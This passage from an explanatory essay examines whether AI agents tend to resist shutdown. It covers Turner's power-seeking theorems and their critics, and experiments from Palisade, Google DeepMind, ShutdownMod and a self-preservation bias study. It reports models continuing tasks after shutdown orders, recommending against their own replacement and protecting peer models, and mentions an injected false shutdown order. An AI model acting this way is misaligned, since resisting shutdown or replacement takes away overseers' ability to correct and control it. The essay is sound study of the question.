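The corollary is about where agents end up, and it applies to any state an agent can stay in, not only to shutdown. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room will tend not to idle for ever in the exact centre, but it may well cross the centre on its way elsewhere. Shutdown is different only because it is terminal. An agent that enters a terminal state stays there, so if it tends not to end up there, it tends not to enter. If engineers will switch the robot back on tomorrow with its goal unchanged, shutdown is no longer terminal. The robot can pass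 through it like the centre of the room, and the corollary doesn't imply that it would resist.

The argument also needs the agent to maximise long-run average reward. If γ is 0, the agent picks whichever next state has the highest reward, and with independent random rewards it is as likely to pick shutdown as either doorway. Gallow also found equal odds for one-off choices. Maximising the average also means that a temporary loss from resisting shutdown doesn't count, even if it lasts a thousand steps, because a finite loss spread over an endless future averages out to 0. In the notation of the coffee example, *c* is 0 unless the loss goes on for ever.

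Under these assumptions, Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. They also conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal policies with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### Agents that don't maximise

Real systems rarely follow optimal policies, but Turner and Tadepalli showed that the counting argument doesn't require optimality. Their theorem applies to any decision process that takes a setting as input, such as a utility function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, *A* and *B*. The process is retargetable from *A* to *B* if permuting the setting can change its choice from *A* to *B*. It is *n*-retargetable if *n* permutations each turn every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*. The new settings must be allowed as inputs, and no two permutations may produce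 the same new setting, even from different starting settings.

By Theorem 3.6, every orbit of an *n*-retargetable process contains at least *n* times as many settings that favour *B* as favour *A*. The proof matches each setting that favours *A* with *n* settings that favour *B*, and never uses any of those twice. In the Pac-Man table, *n* is 2.

An agent that picks the outcome with the highest utility qualifies. So does one that picks the outcome with the *lowest*, since death is worst in only two of the six arrangements. A satisficer, which chooses at random among outcomes that are good enough, also qualifies. If good enough means a utility of at least 3, it is certain to survive in two arrangements and has an even chance in the other four. Even an agent that ignores its utilities and picks an outcome at random survives two times in three.

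This makes the theorem very general, but it also shows that the theorem has little to do with motives. The random agent tends to survive because it survives in two of the three outcomes. It has no reason to resist shutdown, and it doesn't satisfy condition 1, that the agent chooses its actions by their expected effect on its goal.

A process that always picks death, whatever its setting, isn't retargetable. If an assistant always stopped when asked, whatever its task, that choice wouldn't be retargetable either, and the theorem wouldn't apply to it.

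Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms and collects items, to extend the argument to systems that learn. The first room holds a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. Suppose designers reward an agent for the items it holds at the end. If a capable learner stays in the first room, the key must be worth more to it than the sword. Swapping the two values would send it out to fetch the sword, so its training process is retargetable out of the room. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, never left the first room under any such reward, so swapping the values made no difference. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores far better, is probably retargetable.

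Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, because people want algorithms they can train for many tasks. On this view, the only reason the learning agents of 2022 posed no such danger is that they couldn't learn plans complex enough to keep people from deactivating them. The claim about retargetability is plausible for skills like finding the sword, but people might want an algorithm that can learn any task and still always stops on request.

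In the same game, the result depends heavily on whether the count permutes the values of moves or of final outcomes. The player has five possible first moves. Suppose every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. A process that assigns values to the moves and picks the best one will choose a fatal move in four-fifths of the arrangements. A process that assigns values to final outcomes will climb down in most arrangements, because a player who survives can reach far more outcomes.

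### Equal weight for every permutation

Turner and colleagues note that their theorems cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, whereas most real tasks are only partly observable. They also say they haven't proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem requires neither optimality nor a finite environment, but they didn't see how to apply it to partly observable environments with infinitely many states. Tarsney's decision trees use the same permutation symmetry without assuming that the agent's goal is a sum of rewards collected step by step.

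The most important limit is that the count gives every permutation of a reward function equal weight. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some permutations are more likely than others. But they add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

Thorstad thinks we can learn very little from permutations about what an agent will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If we add blackmail and murder to the list of things he might do to her, most permutations favour a crime, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one. Thorstad makes the same objection to a later theorem about goals that agents learn in training.

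He is right that the count alone can't predict behaviour. It measures how small a share of the possible goals favours shutdown, and so how precise designers must be to give an agent one of those goals. Neither paper's mathematics models how well they can do this.

### One shutdown state or many

The count also depends on how many states represent shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions now favour entering Dreamland.

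Thorstad considers two replies. A defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland. The danger would then be easy to avoid, because designers who can't persuade an agent to shut down could offer it Dreamland instead. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a thousand harmless states are no more attractive than one, shutdown can't be unattractive just because it is only one state.

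The second reply is better, but it does have the drawback Thorstad describes. A coffee robot has no reason to choose either Dreamland, however large, or shutdown, because it can't get coffee in either. As in Russell's original argument, its preference depends on what it wants, not on the number of states.

Dreamland changes the agent's environment, while a related objection changes only how the environment is described. Suppose a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller counts the blog's contents as part of the state. Different sequences of actions can then never lead to the same state, so the diagram of states becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same POWER. By the same trick, one could claim that Pac-Man's death is a million different states.

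Turner once accepted this objection but rejects it in a blog post, *MDPs are not subjective*. Engineers decide what an agent observes and which actions it can take, and those decisions, together with how the environment works, determine the model. Whether the game-over screen is one state or "5 googolplex" is therefore a factual question about what the agent's reward function can distinguish. Turner agrees that if it could distinguish that many versions of death, optimal policies would tend to die at once.

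A commenter on the forum version of the post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, objected to this reply on the grounds that the choice of interface is subjective. An engineer could describe Pac-Man with just three states (the start, the ghost and living happily ever after), and avoiding the ghost would then no longer count as seeking power. Turner answered that a forecaster should apply the theorems to each interface that engineers might actually use. He thought it plausible that the choice would make little difference in practice, but didn't claim to have shown it.

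Another commenter, ofer, proposed a harder case: a sales chatbot whose state is all the text that it and the customer have written so far. Suppose the state includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. Closing the window then doesn't reduce the chatbot's options, because it can still write any message at every later step. If rewards are independent and random, every state has the same POWER. Turner agreed, and concluded that goals over text in this model give the agent no general tendency to do anything in particular, including stopping people from interfering.

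The commenter thought this missed the danger. If the chatbot's reward is the money the customer pays, a sufficiently capable chatbot might manipulate the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this claim concerns only one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is about most of them.

They were answering different questions. A goal about payments depends on events that people can interrupt, so condition 2 can hold for that goal even if it fails for most goals about text. Turner's conclusion also requires that the text keep appearing whatever happens in the world. If people can switch off the computer producing the text, shutdown closes off options, and the states no longer all have the same POWER.

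## Whether the argument predicts what trained AI systems do

Training adjusts a language model's numerical weights until its outputs score well. Any goals or habits the model has come from this process, not from a random draw. The theorems' count of possible goals therefore predicts behaviour only if training tends to produce goals in roughly the same proportions.

Turner himself came to doubt this. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 memo, he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" and gives his own two papers as the examples. He regrets spending thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking, and blames a misleading picture of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does. Researchers often describe such a system as trying to maximise its score, or reward. Turner argues that in practice the reward only controls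 how strongly each update changes the network, so the trained network need not aim for reward.

Turner made a related concession to the AI researcher Richard Ngo. Ngo had objected that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computation, which makes it more like a cheat sheet than a skill. He also suggested that neural networks might be good at learning rules of conduct and bad at learning to plan. Such networks could do well under almost any reward function without acquiring convergent instrumental goals, because they wouldn't meet condition 1, that the agent chooses its actions by their expected effect on its goal. Turner first defended optimal policies as a useful simplification, but later wrote that he had been very wrong and that the error had made his work far less useful. He still thinks we can learn something from the theorems about a system that has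 a goal of its own and plans with its own model of the world.

### The overfitting analogy

The memo's main argument comes from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who were answering the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith had considered how likely training is to produce a "schemer", a system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. One argument for expecting a schemer is that a great many goals would give a system a reason to scheme and only a few would make it behave well sincerely, so, other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

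Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn. Suppose a network learns to add four-digit numbers from a sample of solved problems. A function can fit that sample perfectly whatever answers it gives to other problems. There are nearly 20,000 possible sums, so a function picked at random from those that fit would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting a new problem right. Yet trained networks do solve new problems, because training strongly favours some functions over others, and simply counting the functions that fit doesn't account for this.

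Turner thinks a sound version of the argument would require measuring how much of the space of possible weights leads to each kind of behaviour, which is much harder than counting functions. The analogy removes one reason to expect training to favour agents that resist shutdown, but gives no reason to think it favours agents that accept shutdown.

The memo also covers only networks that learn to predict text and then receive some light training on human feedback, setting aside systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. A reader asked Turner about training a powerful system for a very long time on a rich set of tasks, and scoring only the outcomes, until it could pursue goals in all kinds of circumstances. Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, since "you train for agency, you might well get agency", though he didn't think it would obviously end in disaster. This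 is a large concession about shutdown, for a reason that doesn't depend on counting goals. A system that has learned to plan its way through long tasks satisfies condition 1, and any unfinished task gives it a reason to keep running.

### Goals that fit the training data

Thorstad points out that even an agent that is mediocre at learning values, trained on mediocre data, might never come close to most of the permuted goals counted in the theorems.

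Krakovna and Kramar, two DeepMind researchers, had already tried to account for training in the count. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) defines the training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function under which the agent's actions in training were the best available. Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learns to reach a coin that, during training, always lies at the end of the level. The set includes both "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level", because both goals favor the same actions in training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end.

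Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which one action shuts it down. In training, it never visited the shutdown state or any of the states it could reach by staying on. Swapping the rewards a goal gives these states doesn't change how well the goal fits the training data, so the swapped goal is in the set too.

The proof compares shutdown with a state the agent can keep returning to. Let *v* be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. If the agent can go there at once and stay, and the discount rate is 0.9, then *v* = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Suppose a goal gives 12 for shutdown, 1 for each visit to the other state and 0 for everything else. Shutdown is worth 12 and staying on is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. Swapping the 12 and the 1 makes shutdown worth 1 and staying on worth 120, so the agent stays on. The same reversal happens whenever *v*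 is greater than 1. If there are *n* such states, Turner and Tadepalli's theorem implies that at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals in each orbit favour avoiding shutdown, or 90% when *n* is 9.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly assume that the agent learns a goal, and that this goal is drawn at random from those compatible with the agent's training. They also assume that the environment is finite, that the agent cares a good deal about later rewards, and that it can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training. They assume rewards are never negative, which rules out goals that penalize the agent for continuing to run. Finally, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, which by itself tilts the comparison against shutdown. In Turner and colleagues' model, the agent goes on collecting that reward forever.

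The random draw is the hardest assumption to accept. *The Veto Variable* notes that it replaces one idealisation, optimality, with another. Thorstad imagines someone who comes across an unattended albino snake for the first time. They have never had the chance to steal one, but they have learned that stealing is wrong, and the snake's rarity makes no difference. A language model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one either. As in the addition example, what a network learns in training constrains what it does elsewhere. Thorstad grants that present training may contain too few shutdown requests for models to learn from. In that case, experiments are needed to find out whether a model handles them well in a new setting.

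### Shutdown in the middle of a task

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published it in 2026 as *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a message that using the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

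An instruction to comply with shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the instruction was extended to put compliance first even if it interfered with the task. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction was worded to take priority over "literally any other instruction".

The set-up satisfies condition 2, that the goal is better served if the agent keeps running, and condition 3, that the agent can affect its shutdown and knows it. The instructions vary condition 4, the balance between the benefits and drawbacks of resisting. The high rates have at least three possible explanations. The model may have an instrumental reason to stay on, because it can't finish the maths if it is off. It may have received two conflicting instructions and prioritised the wrong one. Or training may have left it with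 a habit of completing tasks, whether or not completing them serves any purpose.

A team at Google DeepMind favours conflicting instructions as the explanation for shutdown resistance. Its paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), reports a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version.

| What the model was told | When shutdown came | Complied at once |
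|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | During the task | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | During the task | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | During the task | 100% |
| The same, and it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | During the task | 100% |
| No advance warning | After the task | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. The 7% isn't comparable with Palisade's figures, because the DeepMind team counted any delay as a failure, even an attempt to hand in the answers early, while Palisade counted only successful resistance.

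Gemini's written reasoning supports the DeepMind reading. Whenever the model had a warning and still failed to comply, its reasoning cited the need to finish the task or save its progress. In 89% of these runs, the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compares the situation to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Most players would assume the voice was part of the puzzle. Some failures were misunderstandings, in which the model treated the instruction to shut down as an instruction to stop responding rather than to run the command.

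These results count against a wish to survive for its own sake, since the prospect of deletion made no difference. They don't show whether the models resisted because their instructions conflicted or because they had an instrumental reason to stay on until the task was done. In the coffee example, an order to put shutdown first raises *c*, what the robot loses by resisting, so a robot that used to resist will comply. If shutdown comes after the task, condition 2 no longer holds, and Omohundro and Russell would expect compliance there too.

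In the discussion under the Google DeepMind post, a co-author distinguished narrow instrumental convergence, in which a model protects the task it has just received, from a general tendency to preserve itself that training has instilled. He saw evidence only of the narrow kind, which he considered manageable because a developer can write limits into the same prompt that sets the task. A critic replied that the theory had always been about the narrow kind. The critic argued that an AI system that works out anew in every session that staying on is useful is about as dangerous as one with a constant tendency to preserve itself, and that nobody can write a prompt that rules out every harmful means to an end.

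The critic is right about the theory, because Russell's robot has no lasting urge to survive and is only trying to complete an errand. But the author is right that the remedy depends on where the goal comes from, and in these experiments it came from the prompt. The Palisade researchers agree that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to finish tasks. One of them adds that you can always find a prompt that removes a given behaviour, and that they found the resistance on roughly their second attempt.

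### Interrupting real work

The most recent test uses programming instead of maths puzzles. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions, and covers seven models, six wordings of the request and 63,000 trials. Each model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from its operator.

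Most models nearly always stopped. They failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on sessions recorded from real developers. Noncompliance was much more common in a smaller run without the signature check. The table gives the Terminal-Bench results and those from a test in which the researchers hid a false shutdown order in a file or query result that the model was reading.

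| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

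Some of what looks like resistance is reasonable caution, because an agent that obeys any text telling it to stop is easy to sabotage. Fable 5 often ignored unsigned requests to stop, but on the same benchmark it complied every time once it could check them.

Caution doesn't explain all the failures. On the developers' sessions, 61% came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. The most common stated reason there was that the task came first. Kimi K3 responded to a warning about its budget by writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", which is close to the coffee robot's reasoning. However, in nearly a fifth of the failures on the developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone, and a model's stated reason may not be what caused its behaviour.

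Some of the evidence also points to habit. The model gave no reason in about half the failures on SWE-bench, and without the signature check it silently carried on in more than three quarters of failures. But habit alone doesn't explain the effect of wording well. The message that produced the fewest failures in all three sets said that the team had cancelled the task and wouldn't use the changes, but didn't tell the model to stop. A model acting purely on habit would have carried on, while one trying to complete the task for the team would no longer have had a reason to. Conflicting instructions would also explain the result, because cancelling the task withdraws the first instruction.

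Like Palisade's experiment, this one mainly tests condition 4, and the cancelled task tests condition 2. Condition 3 holds only in part, because a model could ignore the request but had no means to prevent it. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would get a perfect score. All the goals came from the prompt, so the results don't show how a model would act on a goal it might have picked up in training.

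Models may behave better when they recognise a test. Two other language models judged the benchmark sessions, on average, about 95% or more likely to be tests. They judged the developers' sessions 79% likely to be tests, about the same as transcripts of real use, so the 1.4% figure is the least likely to have been affected by models recognising a test.

### The threat of replacement

None of this shows what a model does when someone threatens to replace it and it has no task to protect. In the discussion of the Google DeepMind post, one reader cited Anthropic's 2025 study of agentic misalignment as a sign that models resist shutdown even without a specific goal. If so, condition 2 can't depend on an unfinished task in those cases, and the resistance must have some other source.

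In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (April 2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 invented decisions about whether to replace one AI system with a slightly better one. Each model faced every decision twice, once in the role of the installed system and once as the proposed successor. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the old system in the first role but installing the new one in the second. The rate was above 40% for 13 of the models and ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4.

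The installed system often cited the cost and risk of switching, while the successor dismissed the same concerns. When a model judged as an outsider, its verdicts were closer to the successor's, so most of the bias came from the installed role. A low score doesn't always indicate good judgement. In a second test with real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted replacement by nearly any rival, including weaker ones.

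As with the replacement coffee robot, the theory predicts less resistance to a successor that will carry on the same work. Telling Qwen3-30B that the new system was a fine-tuned version of the old one lowered its rate from 76.6% to 67.9%. The rate for a variant that reasons at length before answering fell from 33.2% to 16.7%, but its baseline varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 14.9 points) that the drop may be partly noise.

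This may not be self-preservation. The prompt gave the model a role, and a model may argue for its role as a lawyer argues for a client. Because the model only made recommendations, the test provides little evidence about condition 3. Yang, in *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation*, describes findings that models protected other models from shutdown, often without any explicit incentive. These fit the coffee argument even less well, since an agent would do this for instrumental reasons only if the other model helped with its goal. Imitation of human loyalty is at least as plausible an explanation.

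### Models without a single goal

Results this sensitive to wording and role lend some support to a criticism by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that pessimists have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for proof. The argument assumes that an AI system has one narrow goal and pursues it by calculating consequences. He says Anthropic's researchers have found that models are psychologically much more complicated than this. In terms of the four conditions, he doubts condition 1, and he doubts that a model cares about so little else that resisting would sacrifice almost nothing it values.

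Some critics of the essay reply that planning towards goals is too effective to stay rare. If one developer builds a system that doesn't seek power, another can build a stronger one that does. A defender of Amodei's position can answer that a programming agent might understand that more power would help it finish a program and still not seek it, because training shaped it to write code rather than to maximise the chance that the code gets written. The evidence on current models fits the defender's view better, but it comes from tasks in which resisting shutdown would have gained the model very little.

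Amodei still accepts a more moderate version of the worry about power-seeking, and his essay describes other ways a model could come to do the same harm. It might take a moral idea to an extreme and decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals. Training might give it a paranoid or violent personality. Or it might conclude that it is playing a video game that it can win only by defeating everyone else. Gemini 2.5 Pro made a similar but harmless mistake when it mistook a shutdown warning for part of a puzzle.
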